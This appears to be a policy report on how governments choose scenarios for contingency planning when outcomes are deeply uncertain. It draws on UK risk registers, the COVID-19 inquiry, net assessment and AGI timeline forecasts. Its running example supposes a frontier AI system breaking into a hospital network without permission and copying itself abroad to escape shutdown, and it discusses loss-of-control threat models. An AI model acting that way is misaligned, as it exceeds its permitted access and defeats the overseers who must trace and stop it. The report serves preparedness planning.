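# Choosing scenarios for contingency planning when outcomes are poorly known, with frontier AI as the case

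## What a scenario set is for, and why AI outcomes are hard to list

Contingency planning means deciding, before an emergency, who will act, under what legal powers and with what resources. Governments do it for floods, epidemics and power cuts. Some now do it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Planners soon have to ask questions such as what a government must have ready if a frontier AI system acts on outside computer systems without permission. For example, a system that a company runs on its own machines might get into the network of a hospital with which the company has no dealings. Somebody would have to notice, work out whose system it is, and have the authority to stop it.

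A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a date or a probability. A scenario is a coherent account of how an event could unfold, which planners use to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. A contingency plan is the set of actions, powers and resources that a government settles in advance for an event that may not happen. Examples include a telephone line to an AI company that somebody answers at night, or a law that lets a minister order a data centre to shut down.

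Forecasts, scenarios and plans are easy to confuse because they can all concern the same event, such as a break-in. Even a good forecast doesn't supply a plan. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND, point out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. The British Government Office for Science deliberately separates scenarios from plans in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five futures leave out any UK government response, so that officials can try several responses against the same future. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a March 2025 workshop held by Canada's Privy Council Office and a think tank for about 30 security officials,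 researchers and people from industry. They ask readers to set aside which futures are most likely and to consider each one with the question, "What if they occurred?"

### Risk, deep uncertainty and plausibility

A driver who buys car insurance faces risk. The insurer has records of millions of drivers, so it can estimate the number of crashes next year reasonably well, even though nobody knows who will have them. A parent who wants to pay today for the training a newborn will need at forty faces deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. Some of the jobs the child could have do not exist yet, and more records of past careers would help very little. According to the Government Office for Science, more data and better calculation can deal with risk but do not remove deep uncertainty.

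An event is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if we can state the causes that would lead to it from the present, whether or not it is likely, and probable if we should expect it. For someone who takes the train to work, a ten-minute delay this month is probable. A landslip that closes the line for six weeks is plausible, because the line runs through a steep cutting and the winter has been wet. It is possible that every other passenger will stay at home on the same morning for unrelated reasons, but this isn't worth planning for. Plausibility is therefore a separate test, not a low degree of probability. Planners can use the chain of causes that makes an event plausible, since each link is a point where they could notice the trouble or interrupt it.

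### What a set adds, and how it goes wrong

A scenario set is the group of scenarios against which planners test one plan or one organisation. Suppose the government in the hospital example has only one scenario, in which the developer spots the intrusion within an hour, rings the ministry and switches the system off. The resulting plan would need little more than a way for the developer to reach the ministry. Two more scenarios would reveal other needs. In one, the developer denies that the system is its own, so the government needs its own means of tracing it. In the other, the system has copied itself to rented machines abroad, so the government needs another state's help. Comparing the three scenarios also shows what is useful in all of them, here the hospital's ability to keep treating patients with its network down. Planners cannot learn this from a single scenario, however good it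 is, because everything in it looks equally necessary.

A scenario set can still omit a kind of event. The only future in the Canadian exercise that Cass-Beggs and da Mota define by loss of control involves a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Yet the Government Office for Science warns that AI systems outside human control could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability. A government that prepared only for the Canadian futures might be unprepared for a more ordinary system running outside human control in a hospital's network.

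A set can also repeat one kind of event many times. Ten scenarios about break-ins at ten different hospitals look thorough, but they all test the same telephone number. A set can also be too large to use, because adding scenarios to fix omissions soon produces more than anyone will rehearse. When the Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, it had five uncertain factors with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It kept five of those combinations as scenarios.

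### Why frontier AI is a case of deep uncertainty

Experts on frontier AI disagree about what the possible outcomes are, what would cause them and how likely they are. The disagreement about likelihood is easiest to see in the dates they give for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues publish their own estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, gave his estimate to the Wall Street Journal, as the Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Sarma and colleagues quote the figure from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers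 in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026; the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarised them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute polled a standing panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with an outstanding record at predicting world events), in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

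| Source | Whose forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | The authors, November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| Free Press Journal | Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Sarma and colleagues | Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own test | about 2033 |
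| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | 2050 |
| Portfolio | AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |

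The dates in the top and bottom rows are 71 years apart, and much of that difference comes from wording. The AI Impacts survey gives either 2042 or 2098, depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations, and this gap has not been fully explained. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus uses a less demanding definition. Even under a fixed definition, the range of plausible dates is wide. The institute's median expert gives a 25 per cent chance that AGI comes by 2039 and a 25 per cent chance that it comes after 2065, both on the assumption that it comes before 2100, which the same expert considers 80 per cent likely.

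Only 10 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents people at the frontier companies, who publish less than they used to.

The dates also move in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks individual forecasters, who mostly brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushed them back in 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved one median forecast for AI that replaces a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the same group expected the table's more demanding milestone to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. A ministry that tied its preparations to the latest forecast date would have changed its plans twice in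 three years.

Track records are only a limited guide to whose forecasts to believe. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. It found that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. This is a reason to take the near dates seriously, but a weak reason to adopt any one of them, because a good record on next year's progress may not carry over to an event without precedent. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has a track record on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, likewise finds none of them especially reliable.

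If the crisis comes in 2027, a government will have to meet it with the laws, staff and equipment it has now, whereas a crisis in 2050 would leave time to build an agency and train a generation of inspectors.

The experts disagree as much about how fast AI is moving now. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at the developer Anthropic. In November 2026 they concluded that progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, though their evidence was consistent with anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration came from AI systems helping with the research. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi regrets that the missing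 parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

This report led Lifland and colleagues to their date of 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi agreed with the report's direction but gave the same milestone less than even odds in 2027. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones thought too much was missing to draw that kind of conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam instead uses records that OpenAI and Google have released of how their own staff use AI. He finds that the systems manage far shorter tasks in real work than on the tests behind the fast forecasts, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is closer to what matters, but it includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published records in the same detail. The alarmed and the doubtful are therefore partly looking at different companies. *What if automating AI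 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes both kinds of observation. It tentatively extrapolates that AI will carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but also notes that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

In a March 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues describe how people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The review synthesises other people's work, and language models drafted most of its text for human researchers to check, so it is more useful as a summary of the debate than as new evidence. It cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion.

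The authors trace the disagreement to three questions of cause:

- Will present designs reach AGI with more computing power and data, or does somebody have to invent something new? Those who think present designs suffice expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who do not range from the mid-2030s to the 2050s and beyond.
- How quickly would AGI, once it existed, change the economy? Factories took decades to profit from electricity, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. People who expect a slow spread put economic transformation in the 2040s or later, even if they think that the technology itself is near.
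- Once AI can do AI research, does the rest follow in months, in years, or only after a decade or more of obstacles?

The answers can occur in any combination, and some combinations would be awkward for a government. If AI advanced quickly inside the laboratories but spread slowly outside them, officials would see very little of the change. The claim that data cannot resolve deep uncertainty needs some qualification here, because company records of how much research AI already does would help answer the last question, as Sarma and colleagues say. But the companies hold those records, so a planner outside them is left with much the same uncertainty.

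Cass-Beggs and da Mota list several possible outcomes of frontier AI: terrorist misuse, national decline through slow adoption, the gradual displacement of human decision-makers, war between AI powers, tyranny by whoever controls the strongest system, and loss of control. These harms differ in kind, and preparing for one may do nothing for another. They do not claim that the list is complete. Experts also disagree about whether the central event, the arrival of AGI, has already occurred. In an online survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, which Playtech reported in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 per cent said that AGI exists and 3.9 per cent said that nobody can build it. The percentages deserve little weight because the sample is small and the report is second-hand, but all the respondents were given the same definition.

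### Five ways of choosing

Nobody can list every possible outcome, so planners have to choose which scenarios to include. They can rank candidate scenarios by likelihood and impact and prepare for the highest-ranked. They can use net assessment, a long-term comparison of rivals that considers both sides' actions together, to explore where the competition might lead. They can combine the extremes of a few main uncertainties, as the Government Office for Science did. They can start with an existing plan and look for futures in which it fails. Or they can write a deliberately varied set and use it to work out what a government must be able to do, such as shut down a data centre. These methods differ on how a set should cover both slow-building and surprise crises. They also differ on whether scenarios should carry probabilities. Ranking by likelihood requires at least rough probabilities, while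 the Government Office for Science gives none, and Sarma and colleagues prefer choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding to arguing over exact odds.

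## Ranking scenarios by likelihood and impact

A government that prepares for floods, blackouts and epidemics out of one budget has to decide which to prioritize. One way is to estimate how likely each is and how much harm it would do, then spend the most on those that are both likely and very harmful.

The strongest argument for ranking is that money is limited. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official public inquiry, accepts in its *Report and Recommendations In Brief* that preparation costs money even if the event never happens, and that politicians have to choose. The astronomer Lord Rees argued in the House of Lords that limited resources call for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable (*Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2023). He was criticising the British system at the time, but he wanted a better ranking rather than none.

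Ministers also have to compare dangers that have little in common. A minister who can afford either a flood barrier or backup hospital computers, but not both, needs a common scale for flooded streets and cancelled operations. Without one, news coverage may decide what gets funded. Even critics of ranking such as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that a government with no explicit process will react to whichever risk is most prominent at the moment.

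Finally, outsiders can challenge a published ranking, which they can't do with a minister's private hunch. For example, an engineer who thinks the official estimate for a national blackout is too low can point to the number and explain why.

### How a danger gets its place

The British government has ranked civil emergencies since 2005. It keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register, whose July 2026 edition has 95 entries. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) outlines the current method. Officials' instructions for the 2019 assessment, published as evidence by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), give more detail.

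The department that owns each risk first writes a scenario for its reasonable worst case, the most severe version that planners still judge credible enough to prepare for. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without services such as electricity and telephones for several weeks afterwards. Every department has to describe a worst case because otherwise ministers would be comparing a mild flood with a terrible epidemic.

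The department then estimates how likely that scenario is within a fixed number of years and puts it in one of five bands: under 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and over 25. The bands are deliberately wide, so the estimates don't need to be precise. Before COVID-19, health officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to about 14 per cent, which falls in the 5 to 25 band. Any annual figure between roughly 1 and 5.5 per cent would have put it in the same band.

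Next, the department scores the harm, which the current method divides into seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. In 2019, departments scored many indicators, including deaths, evacuations, lost water supply and public outrage, from zero to five. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government, combined these into one score.

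A scenario's likelihood and impact determine its position on a grid called the risk matrix. In 2019 officials used this position to decide what kind of planning a risk needed. Risks in the red part of the matrix were likely to need their own plans. For risks of limited or moderate impact, officials planned only for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power. They used their judgement to decide how to plan for severe but unlikely risks.

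### The horizon and the floor

A ranking also needs rules about what to leave out. Mengesha and colleagues, citing works from 2018 and 2021, report that the British assessment excludes risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Government documents show that the rules have changed several times.

| Edition | Horizon | Minimum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
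| National Risk Assessment, 2014 and 2016 | Five years | 1 in 20,000 over five years |
| National Security Risk Assessment, 2019 | Two years | 1 in 100,000 in the next year |
| National Risk Register, 2026 | Two years for malicious acts, five for everything else | None given in the public guide |

The two-year horizon and the floor of 1 in 100,000 are therefore the rules of 2019. The longer horizon for accidents and natural hazards was back by the 2023 register, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. It is unclear whether officials still apply a floor to the classified assessment. The older floor of 1 in 20,000 over five years was equivalent to the 2019 one, at 1 in 100,000 a year. The 2019 instructions also wrongly convert 1 in 100,000 into 0.00001 per cent instead of 0.001 per cent, so a department that followed the percentage would have admitted risks a hundred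 times rarer than the rule intended.

A likelihood floor is a sensible way to keep the list short for well-studied hazards, but it works badly when experts' estimates differ widely. Suppose experts put the annual chance that an AI system disables hospital networks across the country anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The highest estimate is a hundred times above the 2019 floor and the lowest is ten times below it, so whether the event enters the register depends on which experts the department asks.

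Asking more experts does not settle whether to include an event. If four experts say 1 in 1,000,000 and a fifth says 1 in 1,000, their average is about 1 in 5,000, well above the floor for inclusion, but their median (the middle answer) is 1 in 1,000,000, which keeps the event out. An official would have to choose between the average and the median, and knowing about hospitals or AI would not help with that choice. The wide bands that allowed for large errors in the influenza estimate would not help either, because these experts differ by a factor of a thousand.

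The 2019 rules also let a department include an attack without a numerical estimate if it had credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable. This test would suit a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon, but it fits poorly when an AI system acts without anyone's permission, because there may be no attacker whose intent officials could investigate. The same rules allowed officials to set aside a risk when there was too little evidence to assess it, which is common with a new technology. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to a House of Lords committee, Sam Hilton expected Britain to be poorly prepared for the risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

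The floor is only part of the problem, because some forecasts now put the risks of advanced AI well above it, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. For such risks the horizon may matter more. Lord Rees objected to two-year likelihoods because some threats, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks, grow from year to year. If an AI accident had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening this year and that chance tripled every year, the total would be 0.4 per cent over two years, in the second-lowest band, and nearly 12 per cent over five, in the second-highest. Under the present rules officials would use five years if a faulty system caused the damage and two years if a criminal did, so two events with similar effects on the hospital could be placed far apart on the matrix.

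The government uses the shorter period because malicious threats can change quickly and estimates of them go out of date. But a short period leaves little time to build whatever the estimate shows is needed.

### Influenza and COVID-19

From 2005 until just before COVID-19, British officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk facing the country. In the reasonable worst case of the 2019 assessment, half the population fell ill and 820,000 people died. Officials had one other scenario for human infectious disease, an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza, which they expected to kill 200 people.

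The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains where the smaller number came from. In 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that an outbreak of a new respiratory disease was probable, but that it could not yet estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The method still required figures, so the Department of Health based them on SARS, a coronavirus that caused an outbreak in 2002 and 2003 but not a pandemic. The inquiry calls this a significant error because it implied to everyone later in the process that only influenza could reach pandemic scale.

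The influenza plans dealt mainly with the consequences of mass illness. The worst case left out countermeasures because their effect would depend on the virus, and planners came to treat its illness and deaths as inevitable. They gave little thought to stopping the spread, so they did not work out what large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation would require. For the smaller scenario, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. Successive assessments also mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked the government for it, never received it, and is not satisfied that it ever existed.

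COVID-19 fell between the two scenarios. It was a coronavirus, like SARS, but it spread on the scale of pandemic influenza, and people without symptoms could pass it on. The government resorted to a lockdown whose side effects it had not assessed in advance. Between February and April 2020 the economy shrank by 25 per cent, partly because of the lockdown. In the Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), Lord Arbuthnot put the deaths up to then at about 211,000. He also recalled the head of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team telling his committee that governments around the world regarded the British assessment as a gold standard.

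The death toll was well below the 820,000 in the influenza scenario, but this does not show that the country had prepared for something worse, because the scenario assumed no countermeasures and the actual toll came after months of restrictions. The scenario was large enough, but it led to the wrong preparations because planners had focused on how to cope with a great many sick people, with little thought to reducing the number who fell sick.

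The inquiry concludes that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and MERS, a related disease, and calls its absence from the assessments a fundamental error. Several government departments had told the inquiry that the pandemic was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The inquiry recommends that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

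Another drawback of a single scenario is that people take it for a forecast. Dame Deirdre Hine recorded unease about this in her 2010 review of the swine flu response. It seems to have happened again in early 2020. According to Mark Sedwill, who was cabinet secretary at the time, the government was slow to act because it concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*).

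### Whether ranking was at fault

Defenders of ranking can accept nearly all of this and still keep the matrix. Officials had put a pandemic at the top of the list before one came, and the inquiry says that influenza was, and remains, the greatest risk of this kind. The likelihood floor did not keep coronaviruses out, because a new infectious disease had its own entry, but the scenario in that entry had far too few deaths. If the department had written one scenario with 200 deaths and another with 200,000, each with its own likelihood, the matrix could have shown both. On this view, the fault lay in using one scenario per risk. The register already has separate entries for tidal, river and surface-water flooding, so a ranking can evidently include several scenarios.

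Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency planning team from 2016 to 2020, defended more of the old practice. She told the inquiry that no government can reasonably plan for everything, and that the system relied on building capabilities it could adapt quickly as events unfolded. She also said that several pandemic scenarios would have needed more staff than her team had. That point deserves some weight, because 87 of the 95 entries in the 2026 register are standalone risks, and three scenarios for each would mean 261 assessments to write, score and keep up to date.

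The defenders are right that a ranking does not require a single scenario for each risk, but the British method connected the two. Under the 2019 instructions, officials could leave out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. A coronavirus pandemic would have resembled an influenza pandemic on most of the impact scales, with similar deaths, absence from work and pressure on hospitals, and it would probably have looked less likely. An official who followed the rule carefully could have removed it as a duplicate. Comparing likelihoods therefore helped reduce the set to a single large pandemic.

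That rule would be fairly easy to change. Officials could treat two scenarios as duplicates only if they call for the same response. They would then have kept both influenza and COVID-19, as well as the three versions of the hospital break-in, which need different responses even if the damage to the hospital is identical.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment for the government in 2021, went further and advised that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because nobody can estimate it with much confidence across all risks. The inquiry agrees, as did two former chief scientific advisers who gave evidence. Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy until 2016, reasoned that a very unlikely event with a huge impact still has that impact if it happens. Ministers can still rank risks by impact and by how ill-prepared the country is. Whether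 scenarios should carry probabilities at all is a separate dispute.

The government has accepted part of the criticism. Its main pandemic scenario is now "disease X", an unknown pathogen with a 5 to 25 per cent chance of appearing within five years. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026) states that planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. Each risk still has only one reasonable worst-case scenario, but officials are reviewing whether to use several, and any changes will start in 2027.

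### AI as a chronic risk

The government sorts national risks into acute and chronic ones. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk wears down the economy, security or the way of life over many years. The 2026 guide puts the "evolving impact of artificial intelligence" in the chronic group, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance (the growing failure of drugs such as antibiotics).

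Because of this label, AI has no position of its own on the matrix. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. AI enters the main register indirectly, because each department that owns an acute risk has to show how chronic risks interact with it and make it worse. According to the guide, AI can automate a cyber attack, which makes it faster and puts it within reach of less skilled people. The government added seven risks in July 2026 (Defence Online, 2026). They include a cyber attack on water infrastructure and a widespread failure of digital systems, but none is specifically about an AI system that its developer no longer controls.

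This arrangement produces some useful planning, because the government prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital that has practised working without its network can do so whether a criminal or an AI system brought the network down. But this practice does not help anybody trace an AI system, establish who runs it or order a company to switch it off. As long as AI counts only as a chronic risk, no department has to write an acute scenario that includes those tasks.

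Climate change is also a chronic risk, but floods and heatwaves have their own entries as acute risks, with scenarios, likelihoods and plans. AI could have both kinds of entry too. A runaway AI system hacking into a hospital's network would fit the government's definition of an acute risk as closely as a flood does.

In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had such scenarios in a separate AI risk register. He did not promise to add them to the national register. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that the only active British route for preparing for acute AI events is the National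 Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of what the government could do in an emergency. The department's AI risk register could be another if somebody turns its scenarios into plans, but Jarvis mentioned no plans, exercises or legal powers that depend on it.

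## Net assessment: exploring plausible outcomes of a long competition

Attackers, unlike floods, often change tactics in response to defences. If a hospital secures its own network, a criminal group may break into the company that services its scanners instead. Officials' estimate of the likelihood of the original break-in is then out of date, and their list of risks may not include the new one. A risk matrix doesn't represent these moves and countermoves, whereas net assessment, a method that American defence analysts developed during the Cold War, starts with them.

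Net assessment's rule for choosing scenarios is meant for problems with too little structure to calculate, such as whether hackers will threaten hospitals more in ten years than they do now. The rule is to project long-term trends, consider both sides' behaviour together, and explore several plausible outcomes instead of predicting one.

### Where the rule comes from

Nobody seems to have written the rule down as a single formula. Its parts come from several people over about forty years.

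The comparison of both sides goes back to Andrew Marshall, an economist at RAND. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that a country's military power is meaningful only in relation to another country's. Saying that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960 was not very informative, because other countries' forces had grown too. Lists of divisions and aircraft were not much more informative. In 1940 Germany quickly defeated French and British forces that looked equal to its own on paper. Marshall wanted analysts to work out how two forces would perform against each other in a range of contingencies, each specifying where the war took place and how it began.

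The same paper gives a reason to distrust single predictions. Most of a military budget goes on programmes chosen years ago, so an analyst can forecast a rival's forces fairly well for four or five years. Beyond that, the forecast depends on decisions the rival's military organisations have yet to make, and Marshall thought nobody understood well enough how such organisations decide. He had acted on a similar view in 1961, when he and two colleagues advised the CIA to project alternative Soviet forces five to seven years ahead, according to *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015). The head of the CIA's estimates office resisted, but later estimates did include alternatives.

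In the early 1970s Marshall moved to the National Security Council, which advises the president, and tried to define the new method. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes his memoranda from 1972 and 1973. Marshall wanted assessors to diagnose problems and opportunities without recommending what to do about them. He wanted them to tell senior officials whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse, and what caused it. In 1972 he admitted that the techniques the method needed did not yet exist. In May 1973 he named comparison, diagnosis and trend analysis as its basis.

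Skypek quotes two later, shorter definitions by people who had worked for Marshall. Cohen (1990), in *Net Assessment*, called net assessment "the appraisal of military balances", and Stephen Rosen, in 1991, called it the analysis of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Rosen's definition makes the interaction explicit, but neither mentions several possible outcomes. Skypek's own account covers these most clearly, describing how assessors use long-term trends to explore plausible alternative futures. The condition about structure comes from Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, who explains that assessors rely on scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgement because these work on problems that nobody has yet structured.

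The "net" in net assessment has the same sense as in net profit. An assessor sets one side's actions against the other's, much as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out the government's likely response. A net assessor would include it, because the rival will react to it, but would not say which response is best.

Marshall's proposal met opposition from the start. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the country's most senior military officer, objected that civilians should not assess military matters. A National Security Council memorandum, *Program for National Net Assessment*, cited bureaucratic obstacles and suggested abandoning the effort if work did not begin within a couple of months. An earlier group, which had evaluated nuclear war every year for President Eisenhower and produced a grim assessment in 1956, had already been abolished after Robert McNamara, as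 defence secretary, pressed for this in 1964.

The work survived by moving to the Pentagon, where Marshall directed the Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. Its first study compared American and Soviet ground forces. The office's influence depended heavily on who was defence secretary. Skypek finds that it was greatest under Harold Brown and Donald Rumsfeld, and very limited under Caspar Weinberger. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to close the office and plan how to rebuild it around the department's current priorities. A similar government office for AI would also depend on one minister's interest, which is a problem because its work may take ten years to prove useful.

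### Trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios

Skypek, following Cohen, divides a net assessment into four parts. The first is the study of trends, which matters because a change too small to notice in one year can become large over twenty. Bracken gives the example of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which increased from almost none in the mid-1980s to more than 800 by 2006. An official who compared each year only with the one before would have seen little change.

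A slow trend can also set up a sudden change. Skypek imagines a country that buys combat aircraft for ten years but can't afford precision weapons for them. When its economy improves, it buys the weapons, and its neighbour faces a much greater danger from aircraft it had grown used to. Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a criminal group has collected stolen hospital passwords for years but has only three people skilled enough to use them. An AI system that does the skilled work would turn the whole collection into a threat within weeks.

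Doctrine, the second part, is how an organisation intends to use what it has. In the cyber case, two groups might run the same AI system, one to copy a hospital's patient records quietly and the other to lock its computers and demand a ransom. Counting their systems would rate the groups as equal, although only the second is likely to stop an operation.

Assessors also have to allow for organisations that don't follow a coherent doctrine. Bracken writes that Soviet weapons bureaus with political influence or famous designers consistently got more than their share of the money. American analysts who assumed that each weapon served a careful strategy therefore misread Soviet intentions. Assessors of AI could make the same mistake by treating a company or a government as one person with one plan. For example, a developer's security team may want to delay a release that its sales team has already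 promised to customers.

The third part is the search for asymmetries, or differences between the competitors. According to Bracken, General Motors (GM) spent the 1970s watching Ford and Chrysler, which bought the same steel and hired from the same labour market. It paid too little attention to Toyota and Nissan, which organised production differently and took customers from GM. Asymmetries can also lie in perception. The journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders in several countries in the summer of 1941 and reported that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, a belief that Japan disproved within months.

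Scenarios are the fourth part of a net assessment. Assessors extend the trends into several plausible accounts of how the balance might change over 20 to 25 years, then use them to test their ideas about it. They need more than one account because forecasts fail over that span; Marshall put the limit for forecasts at four or five years. The length of the span matters less than the reason for it. Bracken asks analysts to think deliberately about how long their competition lasts, since officials otherwise work to the news cycle or the next election. In AI, two years may bring as much change as twenty did in tank design.

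War games are a common way to explore a scenario. One team plays the home side (which American planners call Blue), another plays the rival (Red), and a third acts as referee. People who have to make the rival's decisions for a day are less likely to assume that the rival thinks as they do, an error Skypek calls mirror-imaging.

War games can also introduce a distortion of their own by making organizations seem more efficient than they are. In a planning game at RAND, Marshall found that both sides designed forces that were more efficient than real ones and scrapped outdated weapons unusually fast. Their forces looked like the product of a single clear policy, which is rare in real forces. A game about hospitals might go wrong in the same way if the Blue team replaced every old computer in its first turn. The referee could prevent this by making the team get a budget approved first.

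### Simple models and missing facts

Bracken distrusts large mathematical models for problems of this kind. He argues that their builders often choose assumptions that make the calculation easier and say little about how uncertain the relationships between the variables are. Few readers can follow the result well enough to object. He advises analysts to "model simple and think complex", which means using a few numbers and trends and concentrating on what they imply. His example is a two-hour study of British fighter losses in 1940, which he credits with the decision to evacuate the army from France instead of reinforcing it.

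A simple model is also easier to correct when a fact is missing. In the 1950s, RAND analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because they did not know that the Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had unreliable engines and that many would have broken down over the Arctic. A few people in the intelligence agencies knew this, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling RAND, and the Pentagon officials who read the studies had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. More elaborate calculations would not have helped. A government that assesses AI without seeing the companies' records of what their systems do is in much the same position.

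Often nobody has made an estimate. In the 1970s, Bracken heard the strategist Herman Kahn tell a Pentagon audience that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn said that two junior people had worked on the question for a couple of days the week before, and that this was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it.

Bracken recommends looking for neglected problems by regularly asking, "Where will current trends in my organization lead if nothing is done?" The question is about the planners' own side, which they tend to examine less suspiciously than the rival. For example, a hospital might decide every spring to keep its old scanners for one more year, which is reasonable each time because the scanners work and the money is needed elsewhere. After ten such decisions, without anyone having chosen this outcome, the hospital depends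 on machines whose makers no longer issue security updates.

### AI-enabled attackers and defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures the length of the cyber tasks these systems can complete by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It first estimated that this length doubled every eight months and later revised the figure to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends, as the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

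Suppose that the best system today can complete a one-hour task. After two years, the best system could complete a task of about 8 hours if task length doubled every eight months, or about 34 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months. Recent models have beaten both trends, so the result could be longer than 34 hours. Progress could also follow the faster trend for one year and then stop, which would leave the best system at about 6 hours.

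So far this is only a projection of one capability. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them, so the assessment has to include how quickly they make those repairs. It also has to include open models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't take back a model that a criminal has downloaded, though it can deny criminals access to a closed system.

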